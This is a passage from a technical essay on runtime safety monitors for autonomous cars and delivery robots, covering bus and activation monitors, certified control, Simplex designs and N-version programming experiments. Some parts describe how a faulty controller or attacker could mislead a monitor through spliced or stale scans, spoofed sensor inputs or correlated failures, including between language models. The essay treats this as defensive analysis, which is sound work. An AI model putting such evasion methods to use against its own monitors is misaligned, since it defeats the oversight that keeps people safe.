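Bus traffic can also reveal a fault before the vehicle's behaviour changes. Each CAN message has a numerical identifier, and when two units transmit together, the message with the lower identifier goes first. A faulty or hacked unit that floods the bus with low-numbered messages can therefore delay others, possibly including a command to brake. On a straight, empty road, this might have no visible effect until the car needs to brake. *Guardauto* (2020) describes a protection system for self-driving cars that counts the messages in a sliding time window and treats a sudden increase as a possible attack. The system also runs a small program on the driving computer to record how much processor time and memory each part uses.

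A bus monitor can observe only the signals that the bus carries. *Runtime Monitoring*, a guide from the Austrian research institute AIT, advises that a monitor must be able to observe every signal in the formal requirements. A monitor on a bus that carries only speeds and brake commands therefore cannot check a requirement about pedestrians.

### Runtime verification with instrumented code

Runtime verification means checking, while a system runs, whether its behaviour satisfies a property written in formal logic. If the bus doesn't carry the signals needed for this check, engineers can instrument the system's code by adding instructions that report what the program is doing.

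For the delivery robot, the engineers might proceed as follows:

1. They write a property. For example, whenever the network reports a person within two metres, the controller must command the brake within 0.2 seconds. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to "always" and "eventually", this is G(person → F[0, 0.2] brake).
2. A tool generates a monitor from the formula. This monitor is a small program that starts a timer at each report of a person and clears it at the next brake command.
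3. The engineers insert one instruction where the network reports a person and another where the controller commands the brake. Each sends the monitor an event with a time stamp.
4. The monitor gives a verdict. If the network reports a person at 10.00 seconds and the brake command comes at 10.12, the property still holds. If another report comes at 14.30 and there is no brake command by 14.50, the controller has violated the property.

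The monitor can never confirm that an "always" property is true, because a violation might still come, but it can sometimes detect a violation early. Suppose the property also forbids acceleration while the timer runs. If the robot accelerates after 0.05 seconds, the monitor can report a violation without waiting for the remaining 0.15 seconds. Kane and colleagues' EgMon algorithm checks eagerly in this way.

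In this example, instrumentation can't reveal a missed detection. If the network fails to detect the person, it sends no event, the timer never starts and the property still holds. The monitor checks the controller's response to the network's report, but not whether that report is correct.

Properties can also describe the network's outputs over time. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for checking such properties and connects it to a driving simulator. A typical property requires that an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 remain a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five images. A violation suggests an error even though the monitor doesn't know what the object is, but a network that consistently misclassifies the cyclist passes the check.

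The computation no longer needs a large machine. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a test in which a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, checked 60 properties from the boot of an autonomous car during a two-hour, 87-kilometre drive. It detected 23 violations, including three in which the estimated assurance against a collision fell below its threshold while the car merged into dense traffic. This is good evidence that the method can keep up with a real vehicle, but the count of violations doesn't measure how many hazards the monitor missed.

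### Comparing modules with each other

A monitor can catch some of the network's mistakes by comparing its output with that of another module. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera software doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) turned such comparisons into a general method in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* and tested it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

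Fault detection determines whether anything is wrong, and fault identification determines what is wrong. Identification matters because faults differ in severity. Failing to locate a car on the far side of a divided road is less serious than missing a pedestrian ahead. Identification also helps developers find the component they need to improve.

The method is based on a diagnostic graph whose nodes represent either failure modes, such as "the camera software missed an obstacle", or relations among them. Some relations come from tests that compare two outputs and return pass or fail, while others come from prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. A line connects each relation to the failure modes it concerns. A temporal version joins the graphs of successive moments, so a test can also check whether an obstacle has vanished from one moment to the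 next.

Given the test results, the monitor must work out which failure modes are active. Antonante and colleagues compared three ways to do this.

The deterministic variant looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. If the camera disagrees with both the laser scanner and the radar, a single camera fault explains both disagreements, so the monitor identifies the camera as faulty. If the only failed test compares the camera with the scanner, either could be at fault. In the Apollo experiments, this variant treated a failed test as proof of a fault but drew no conclusion from a passed test.

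The probabilistic variant allows for false alarms and missed faults. In its simplest form, each failure mode i in a test has a probability dᵢ of making the test fail when it is active and aᵢ when it is not. With fᵢ equal to 1 for an active failure mode and 0 for an inactive one,

P(pass) = ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ).

Suppose a camera fault makes the test fail with probability 0.9, and a healthy scanner causes a false alarm with probability 0.02. If only the camera is faulty, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.1. The monitor uses a factor graph, a diagram of how these probabilities multiply together, to combine them across all tests and search for the most likely set of faults.

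The formula treats the two faults as independent chances to fail the test. If a scanner fault also has a detection probability of 0.9, the formula predicts that the test will pass only 1% of the time when both sensors are faulty. But if both miss the same obstacle, their outputs agree and the test passes. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in comparison tests. The formula is therefore least accurate for common-cause failures.

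The learned variant is a graph neural network whose nodes represent the failure modes and test results. It learns from labelled examples how to combine information from neighbouring nodes. Antonante and colleagues tried four designs, and GraphSAGE did best on data from single moments.

### The experiments on Apollo

The monitored part of Apollo consisted of three obstacle detectors, for camera, laser scanner and radar, and a module that fused their results. Each of the four outputs could miss an obstacle or report a false one, place an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or misclassify it. Each of the six pairs of outputs had three tests, for a total of 18.

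Antonante and colleagues recreated failures in ten simulated scenarios. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. In another, an overturned truck blocked the lane, as in a real accident in Taiwan. Others involved traffic cones, a cyclist and two turkeys. They varied the time of day and added rain and fog. The simulator supplied the true positions of all obstacles, so they could label every failure. They collected 1,650 single-moment samples and kept 165 for the final test.

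They compared their methods with two simple baselines. The plain baseline attributes a failed test to everything involved in it, while the ranked baseline attributes it only to the component that the designer considers less reliable. The table gives the percentage accuracy on single moments.

| Method | Identification, overall | Identification, outputs | Identification, modules | Detection, overall |
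|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 96.72 | 83.03 | 76.67 |
| GraphSAGE | 92.84 | 96.46 | 81.97 | 76.67 |
| Deterministic | 91.06 | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 |
| Ranked baseline | 92.39 | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 |
| Plain baseline | 84.85 | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 |

The factor graph identified faults best overall, but it beat the ranked baseline by less than one percentage point. Adding a second moment raised accuracy only to 93.60%. These accuracies overstate performance because most failure modes are inactive most of the time, and each one correctly left inactive counts as a success. The factor graph identified 67.12% of the failures that occurred, and it was right 85.22% of the time when it reported one.

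The simple methods were clearly better than the factor graph at detection. They raise an alarm whenever a test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple baseline suffices for detection. This matters for safety monitors because identifying the failed module is of little use to a monitor that can only brake.

In another scenario, which was not in the training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera software didn't, so the test comparing them failed. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. The monitor only raised alarms, but it left plenty of time for something else to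 brake.

The alarm stopped when the deer was outside the radar's field of view for a few metres and the camera and laser scanner software both missed it. All the tests passed, and the monitor reported no fault. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could assume that an obstacle still exists after it leaves the radar's view. That would have worked here because the radar had already detected the deer, but it wouldn't help if all the detectors missed the animal from the start.

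The factor graph took 0.79 milliseconds per moment on average, so computing time was not a problem. The main limitation is that all the tests were in simulation, mostly in scenarios designed to stress the software. The monitor's false alarm rate over a year of ordinary driving remains unknown.

### Inside the neural network

Comparing modules works best for geometry, such as where an obstacle is. It is less useful for the colour of a pedestrian light, which the laser scanner and radar can't detect. For such cases, engineers try to judge whether to trust a single network from its inputs, internal values or outputs.

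Input checks are meant to detect out-of-distribution images, which differ substantially from the training data. In a simple version, Dario and colleagues measure each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and reject it if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Such a check doesn't depend on the network, which is convenient for engineers. But Ferreira and colleagues note that this independence makes it harder to predict where a particular network will fail, since two networks can respond differently to the same image.

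Checks on outputs often start with the network's confidence score. A low score may indicate uncertainty, but networks can be wrong with high confidence. Uncertainty estimates are meant to be more reliable. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. If the answers vary widely, the monitor treats the result as uncertain. The repeated runs take time, and Ferreira and colleagues say that methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use.

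Activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes an image, lie between the input and the output. (Monitors for language models can also read the model's written reasoning.) One way to use them is a box monitor, which Dario and colleagues applied to a network that finds runways. For the delivery robot's network, it would work like this:

1. Engineers choose a layer near the output and run the training images through the network. For each person the network correctly detects, they record that layer's activations.
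2. They group similar records into clusters.
3. For each cluster, they note the lowest and highest value of every unit. These ranges form a box.
4. When the robot is in use and the network detects a person, the monitor checks whether the activations fall inside any box. If they don't, it rejects the detection.

Suppose the layer has only two units. People facing the camera give the activations (0.8, 0.1), (0.9, 0.2) and (1.1, 0.3), while people seen from the side give (0.2, 1.0), (0.3, 1.2) and (0.4, 1.3). The first group's box runs from 0.8 to 1.1 on the first unit and from 0.1 to 0.3 on the second. The other group's box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 on the first unit and from 1.0 to 1.3 on the second. A new detection at (1.0, 0.2) falls inside the first box, so the monitor accepts it. A litter bin that the network labels as a person might give (0.6, 0.7), which lies outside both boxes, so the monitor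 rejects it. If the monitor used a single box around all six records instead of one per cluster, that box would run from 0.2 to 1.1 on the first unit and from 0.1 to 1.3 on the second, and the monitor would accept the litter bin.

The monitor only compares numbers, so it is fast and engineers can follow every decision. But this version checks only the objects the network has detected, so it cannot catch the network failing to detect a pedestrian, which is the more dangerous error for a robot on a pavement.

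Other monitors learn which activations precede a mistake. The one in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) takes 112 features from each of several points in the main network and feeds them to a smaller neural network. The smaller network may find patterns that boxes miss, but it is a second network that engineers can't fully verify.

### Unusual inputs and dangerous errors

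Researchers often test these monitors by mixing ordinary images with unusual ones and counting how many of the unusual ones the monitor flags, which is a poor measure of safety. The delivery robot's network may detect every pedestrian on its first snowy day, even though all the images are unusual. On a sunny day like thousands in its training data, it may overlook a woman in a beige coat against a beige wall. A monitor that flags snow scores well on the usual test but doesn't catch the network's failure to detect her.

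Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a monitor detects the network's actual errors. They cite their earlier experiments, in which most out-of-distribution detectors gave many false alarms and missed many errors when judged this way. Some of these detectors had performed well in the papers that introduced them. Detectors based on confidence scores also seem to be worse at finding errors than at finding unusual images.

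Even an error need not be dangerous. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may change nothing, while missing a pedestrian can be fatal. Recent benchmarks therefore use three measures that Guérin and colleagues proposed:

- safety gain, for the dangerous cases that the monitor catches;
- residual hazard, for those that it misses;
- availability cost, for the safe cases that it wrongly rejects.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to several monitors, counting only misperceptions that would create a hazard. A simple statistical classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, had the highest safety gain. The paper's own monitor, which uses fuzzy logic, reduced the residual hazard by a similar amount and had a lower availability cost than the others. The results partly support an earlier claim that monitors that check only a network's inputs may do no better than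 random ones.

Even the easier task of detecting unusual images can be hard when false alarms must be rare. *TERMon* (2026) reports a test on a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The test images included photographs of house numbers, for which the network has no correct category. The detector measured how far eight internal statistics lay from their normal values, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary images. It flagged only 4.9% of the house numbers. Adding activations from three more layers brought the number of statistics to 232 but raised the detection rate only to 5.4%. Some ordinary pictures are hard for the network to classify and produce much the same internal values as the house numbers. The detector did much better on images with strongly altered contrast, flagging 76.2% of them.

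This was one small network with one set of statistics, and other detectors may do better. But even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a robot. At ten images a second, it means a false alarm every ten seconds on average, unless the monitor waits for several alarms in a row.

Combinations of monitors have done better in complete systems. Ferreira and colleagues describe an experiment by Cofer and colleagues on an aircraft that taxied under the control of a neural network. Its four monitors used sources including other sensors and conventional image processing. In the experimental data, they kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. Like the Apollo monitors, this design checked the network against other sources of information. That seems a more promising use of internal access than reading one network's activations, although nobody has tested the two approaches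 on the same task.

### Objections and replies

Advocates of separation object that shared inputs mislead both the system and its monitor, as when dirt on a shared camera lens hides a staircase. The deer case is similar, although the detectors used different sensors.

The reply is that the company can add internal access and keep the separate scanner and brake, which still work when the lens is dirty. The scanner offers no protection against stairs, so even a camera-based monitor that catches half of the network's mistakes there is an improvement. Sharing the camera therefore reduces independence only where the monitor would otherwise have had something independent to rely on. This argument seems right as long as the company keeps the same routes. If it starts sending the robot past staircases because the monitor can now detect some of them, the risk may rise.

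Another objection is that instrumentation changes the program's timing. If the robot's control program must finish each cycle in 50 milliseconds and normally takes 48, instrumentation that adds three milliseconds makes it miss the deadline, so the monitor causes the fault it was meant to detect. As Masson noted, such changes can also invalidate an earlier certification. Removing the instrumentation after testing doesn't solve the problem, because the program then runs with timing that nobody has tested.

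The objection has little force against bus monitors, because they only receive data. Engineers can address it for instrumented code by leaving the extra instructions in permanently, certifying the program with them, and running the analysis on a separate computer. The objection is harder to answer for activation monitors. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the volume of data from internal layers may be too much for some real-time systems. Some designs reduce the volume by recording only whether each unit is active, but this loses the exact values.

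Certification also remains a problem if the monitor depends on the network's camera, because the company then can't use ISO 26262 to split the safety requirement between the two. It may still want the monitor for the hazards it catches, but it must find another argument for certifying the network.

The last objection is that the monitor must change whenever the system does. If the company retrains the delivery robot's network every week, the new network's activations may have quite different ranges, and last week's boxes could reject correct detections or accept false ones.

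Advocates of access can answer that much of this work is automatic. A box monitor requires no change to the network, and a computer can run the training images through the new version and record new ranges. Monitors that compare modules are even less sensitive to retraining, because they read only the modules' outputs. A laser scanner and a camera should give the same position for a person, whatever happens inside the camera's network. However, the Apollo factor graph learned its probabilities from a particular version of the software, so those may also become outdated. Computing new boxes or probabilities is quick, but someone must then check that the updated monitor still catches dangerous errors, and a company that retrains every week would have to repeat that check each time.

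## The case for letting the supervised system help its monitor

Even a monitor with access to the network's internals has to interpret what it reads. Advocates of cooperation would give more of this work to the supervised system. The system would submit evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor would only check the evidence.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that self-driving cars need this arrangement. In their view, a conventional monitor, which interprets the scene itself, is unlikely to have three properties at once:

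- It is verifiable if it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It is tolerant if it intervenes only when the proposed action is really dangerous.
- It is sensitive if it prevents collisions, and does not merely soften them, across a wide range of typical conditions.

A tolerant monitor therefore has few false alarms, and a sensitive one has high coverage.

The argument has four steps:

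1. Road tests cannot show that a car is safe enough. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below that of human drivers, and any change to the code would invalidate the evidence. Engineers therefore need proofs.
2. Proofs are affordable only for small programs. The verified core of one operating system, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took 25 to 30 person-years.
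3. A monitor that is both tolerant and sensitive must distinguish real dangers from harmless things that resemble them, which takes sophisticated perception.
4. On the road, such perception usually relies on large neural networks, which nobody can verify.

Existing designs fit this argument. Automatic emergency braking uses radar and brakes only when the car ahead is so close that braking is essential. This rule is simple and tolerant, but the car may brake too late to avoid a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, uses the car's full perception system to locate other road users. It can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it depends on software that engineers can't verify.

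The delivery robot's monitor is verifiable and sensitive to anything in its scanning plane because it brakes for every reflection within 1.05 metres. But in heavy snow, the laser reflects off snowflakes and the robot hardly moves. The designers could make the monitor ignore close reflections until they account for 10% of the scan, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a motorcycle on a road may block fewer points than that. Filtering out the snow properly would take an algorithm that is much harder to verify.

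### Principle or present technology

Jackson and colleagues use examples to argue that the conflict exists, but they do not prove it. They give two reasons why engineers cannot verify perception. First, verification tools cannot handle large networks. That was still true in 2026, when Zheng and colleagues described complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach, but tools may improve. Second, nobody can write down exactly what a perception network should report for every possible image, so even with better tools, engineers would have nothing precise to prove.

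Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, work around the missing specification by narrowing the perception task. A car can avoid collisions by staying out of every occupied area, whatever occupies it. They reviewed investigation reports on four fatal crashes under automated control. According to the reports, the system in each crash either failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. In one case, the software disregarded a pedestrian because it kept changing how it classified the person.

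Their safety layer is a monitor that groups laser points into obstacles with a conventional geometric algorithm. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes. The algorithm detects every obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. This bound gives a speed limit. Suppose that for the driverless van a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The algorithm then detects an obstacle half a metre tall from up to 40 metres away. If the van takes 0.5 seconds to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second, it can stop within that distance from about 19 metres per second, or 69 kilometres per hour. Below that speed, it can stop for any stationary obstacle of that height, even if the network misses it.

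So a monitor with its own perception can be verifiable and, for stationary obstacles, sensitive. But Perception Simplex is not very tolerant, because its safety layer has no information about lanes and may brake for an obstacle beside the car's path. The conflict therefore remains. It looks like a limit of present technology for obstacles, but is closer to a limit of principle for a hazard such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, because no geometric rule defines the pedestrian's intention.

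### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose certified control, in which the monitor no longer interprets the scene. The design relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but it can multiply them in an instant. *Planning to Stop* (2026), a paper on robot motion planning, relates the design to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with evidence of its safety that the recipient can check.

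In certified control, the main controller submits a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings signed by the sensor, and sometimes an interpretation, such as the position of the lane lines. The monitor checks the certificate and, if it passes, forwards the action to the motors. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

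A conventional monitor stops the robot only if it detects a danger. Under certified control, the controller must demonstrate to the monitor that the way is clear, and the monitor stops the robot if it doesn't.

### A certificate for a clear lane

The most developed certificate shows that a laser scanner has found no obstacle within the stopping distance. Richmond (2020) explains it in detail in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from the same project. Suppose the delivery robot plans to continue at full speed along a path 60 centimetres wide, and its designers allow gaps of up to 3 centimetres between readings.

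1. The scanner adds the time to each reading and signs it.
2. The controller discards the readings it attributes to snow and selects a few of the others for the certificate.
3. The monitor checks the signatures and times.
4. It checks that every point is at least 1.05 metres ahead, the robot's stopping distance.
5. It projects the points onto an imaginary upright plane 1.05 metres ahead. A point at forward distance f and sideways distance s moves to s × 1.05/f, so a reading 2.1 metres ahead and 20 centimetres to the right lands 10 centimetres to the right.
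6. It checks that the projected points come within 3 centimetres of both edges of the path and that neighbouring points are no more than 3 centimetres apart. Nineteen well-placed points are enough.

Each reading is evidence that the laser beam travelled unobstructed to that point. Since no gap on the plane is wider than 3 centimetres, any obstacle wider than that would block at least one beam. An obstacle closer to the scanner blocks a wider part of the plane, so the guarantee holds all the way to the robot.

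The project's scanner has 16 rows of beams, so its monitor also limits the vertical gaps. The guarantee covers obstacles that are wider than the horizontal limit and taller than the vertical limit. It may not cover a thin pole or a parking barrier that lies between two rows.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks correctly. They also proved the geometric argument and confirmed it with an automatic solver for up to about 100 points. The vehicle's safety then depends on the monitor, the scanner, the low-level controller and the brakes, but not on the snow filter or any neural network. The designers must fix the limits in advance, because a controller that could set its own stopping distance or maximum gap could make almost any certificate pass.

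### The experiments with a model car

The researchers tested the certificate on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way was clear. They then hung plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered them out as snow. This left a gap in the certificate, and the monitor rejected it.

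The monitor had 32 lines of code, few enough to verify. The controller had 2,162, almost 70 times as many, but most of them came from two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio is weak evidence about this particular task. Richmond's controller also reduced each scan from more than 25,000 points to about 70. The monitor then needed 0.6 milliseconds to check a certificate, while the scanner took about 50 milliseconds to produce the next scan.

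These experiments show that the design can work, but they do not measure how often it fails. The allowed gap also determines what the monitor can guarantee. With one setting that Richmond considered, a certificate could rule out an obstacle 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. That is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Smaller gaps would let the monitor rule out narrower obstacles but would require larger certificates.

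The monitor is also not perfectly tolerant. It stops the car for a paper bag just as it does for a falling rock of the same size, because both leave the same gap in a certificate.

### Certificates for camera images

A laser reading has a direct physical meaning, but a single pixel does not. Certificates based on images therefore give weaker guarantees.

Jackson and colleagues built a monitor for lane lines. The controller submits the image and its proposed lines, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lines. It also rejected a correct line because the paint had faded.

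Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line and might pass both checks. The researchers therefore added laser points to show that the lines lay on the ground. When they raised one of two tape lines onto a platform, the monitor rejected the certificate. But the controller supplied no evidence for its estimate of where the ground was, so engineers must also trust its ground-finding algorithm.

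Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, provide better numbers. They applied the idea to three German shunting signs, one of which means stop. A neural network finds a sign and submits the image, the sign's position and its type. The monitor looks for two shapes of similar size at the angle expected for that type. On 28,283 generated images, the check reduced false detections from 4,597 to 2, from 3,545 to 3 and from 5,944 to 0 for three versions of the network. It also rejected many correct detections, lowering the share of signs found by the smallest network from 58% to 50%.

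This trade-off is worthwhile for a signal that permits the train to move, because rejecting the signal only delays the train. It is not worthwhile for a stop sign. The network submits no certificate for a sign it has missed, so Roßbach and Leuschel rely on other measures for stop signs. The few false detections that passed also show that a check on an image can accept bad evidence.

### Synergistic Simplex

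Certified control requires a new kind of controller that can justify each action. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conventional monitor of Perception Simplex and lets it exchange information with the learned system.

Information passes in both directions between the learned system and its monitor. If the system proposes an unsafe action, the monitor can send back the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of an obstacle, and request a new plan. The monitor checks the new plan and brakes if that plan also fails. This is safe as long as the check never approves an unsafe action and braking is still possible.

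Information from the learned system to the monitor is more controversial. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards prohibit a verified monitor from using unverified outputs of a learned component. They relax this rule for certain outputs, depending on how these relate to the function that the monitor protects, here obstacle detection:

- The monitor may use an output if neither function feeds into the other. Their example is lane detection.
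- It may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as an image-processing stage, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor.
- It may not use anything computed from the detector's output either, because this would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

Given the lane lines, the monitor can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignore any others.

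The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and it covers the case where obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. The monitor then has correct lane lines and its own verified obstacle detector, so the probability of an unsafe outcome from the missed obstacle is zero, as in Perception Simplex.

If both functions fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's behaviour unsafe, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does so when nothing corrects it, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of an unsafe outcome is then:

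- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) without a monitor.

If these probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the results are 0.30, 0.44 and 0.65. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design's guarantees cover this case, and that a car with wrong lane lines is in danger anyway. But a lane error can be harmless by itself. Suppose the lines are a metre off and the car is heading straight for a parked lorry that the network has missed. Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex might place the lorry in the next lane and only release the throttle.

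How often both functions fail together is therefore very important. The rule for permitted outputs does not determine this, because two functions can satisfy the rule and still depend on the same earlier stage. In the experiments, one end-to-end network produced both the lane lines and the obstacle list from the same camera and laser scanner, so a fault in a shared part could affect both.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the driving simulator CARLA, on empty roads in clear daylight. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times in each situation.

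| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The increase from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten runs are too few to determine its size. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either monitor and 10.5 seconds without one. No design hit the obstacle near the lane, but the obstacle was never in the way, so this is not evidence of safety. The tests also assumed correct lane detection, so they did not cover the case in which the new link adds risk.

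A test in another simulator, nuPlan, examined the monitor's requests for a new plan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the monitor had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication together in one vehicle.

### Misleading evidence and trusted sensors

One objection to cooperation is that a faulty controller may give its monitor misleading evidence. If the network has overlooked a pedestrian, relying on it to confirm that the way is clear seems unwise.

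Advocates of certified control reply that the check only needs to be sound, meaning that whenever the monitor accepts a certificate, the action is safe. The monitor may reject good evidence, since this only stops the vehicle. It does not have to rely on the controller's conclusion, and a poor controller merely fails to get its actions approved.

Richmond tests this reply on a mailbox inside the stopping distance. If the controller includes any readings from the mailbox, those points are too close and the certificate fails. If it leaves them all out, the certificate has a gap or does not reach the edge of the lane. If it invents readings to fill the gap, they lack valid signatures. The reply works here if the mailbox is larger than the permitted gap. It is weaker for images, as the train signs show, and it does not apply to Synergistic Simplex's lane lines, which the monitor uses without checking.

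Rejecting good evidence also has a drawback. A software fault in the controller can stop a car that was in no danger, and Jackson and colleagues admit that this is a problem when stopping is risky.

The reply also depends on the sensor being accurate, because a signature shows only that a reading came from the scanner. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a glass door. The laser passes through the glass and hits the wall behind it. The readings are genuine, but they don't show the door, so the monitor accepts a certificate for driving into it. Richmond's analysis likewise excludes attackers who place reflective surfaces on the road. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) reports a similar gap in other monitoring designs, whose guarantees assume that the monitor's estimates are either exact or wrong at random. An attacker who controls the monitor's inputs can cause errors that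 are not random.

Genuine readings can also mislead if they are old. In the project's security test with lane images, the monitor accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old and stopped the vehicle if no certificate arrived in that time. It caught simple attempts to send wrong lines, altered images, old images or nothing. But the delivery robot travels 1.2 metres in 0.8 seconds, more than its stopping distance, so its monitor would need a much stricter limit. All the readings in a certificate should also come from the same scan. Otherwise a faulty controller could hide a pedestrian who crosses from right to left by combining the left half of a scan taken before she crosses with the right half of one taken after.

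The model car's laser certificates did not yet include signatures. In separate timing tests, a scheme using a secret shared by the scanner and monitor signed and checked 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds, so signatures should be fast enough to use.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest a variant in which the monitor has its own sensor and the certificate only indicates where to look. This would suit the delivery robot, whose monitor already has a scanner. The controller could list 19 directions in which the path is visible between the snowflakes, and the monitor would measure those distances itself. The controller could then no longer forge or delay a reading, and the controller and monitor would not have to share a sensor. The monitor would still miss the glass door or a staircase leading down.

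## Whether separately built monitors fail independently

ISO 26262 lets engineers argue for independence on the basis of mechanisms alone. Researchers have tested independence against failure records, first with ordinary programs and later with a monitor that watches a neural network.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a million. Advocates assumed this independence. Some proposed testing safety programs by running two versions and trusting any answer they agreed on.

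Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

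Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Finally, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

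Some joint failures would happen by chance. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i and the failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails on a given input, and that exactly one does, are

P₀ = ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ × Σᵢ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

The probability that at least two programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently, there would be about 127 joint failures over a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. The observed number was ten times as large, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

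Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and corrected. Programs from the two universities also had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults.

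The experiment used only one problem and programs of only 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this problem, not that N-version programming is useless. Some of its advocates attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. A later experiment, reported in Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), is also evidence against assuming independence.

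The result also holds when AI agents write the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. By the count in Shape of Code, agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The observed numbers were 426, 424 and 424. Agents from different companies evidently make similar mistakes, which is also a problem when one language model monitors another.

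None of these ratios applies directly to a robot, because the students and the agents all solved the same problem from identical inputs, while a safety monitor solves a simpler problem than the controller and often has its own sensors. The reason for the joint failures might still apply.

### Why hard situations defeat both components

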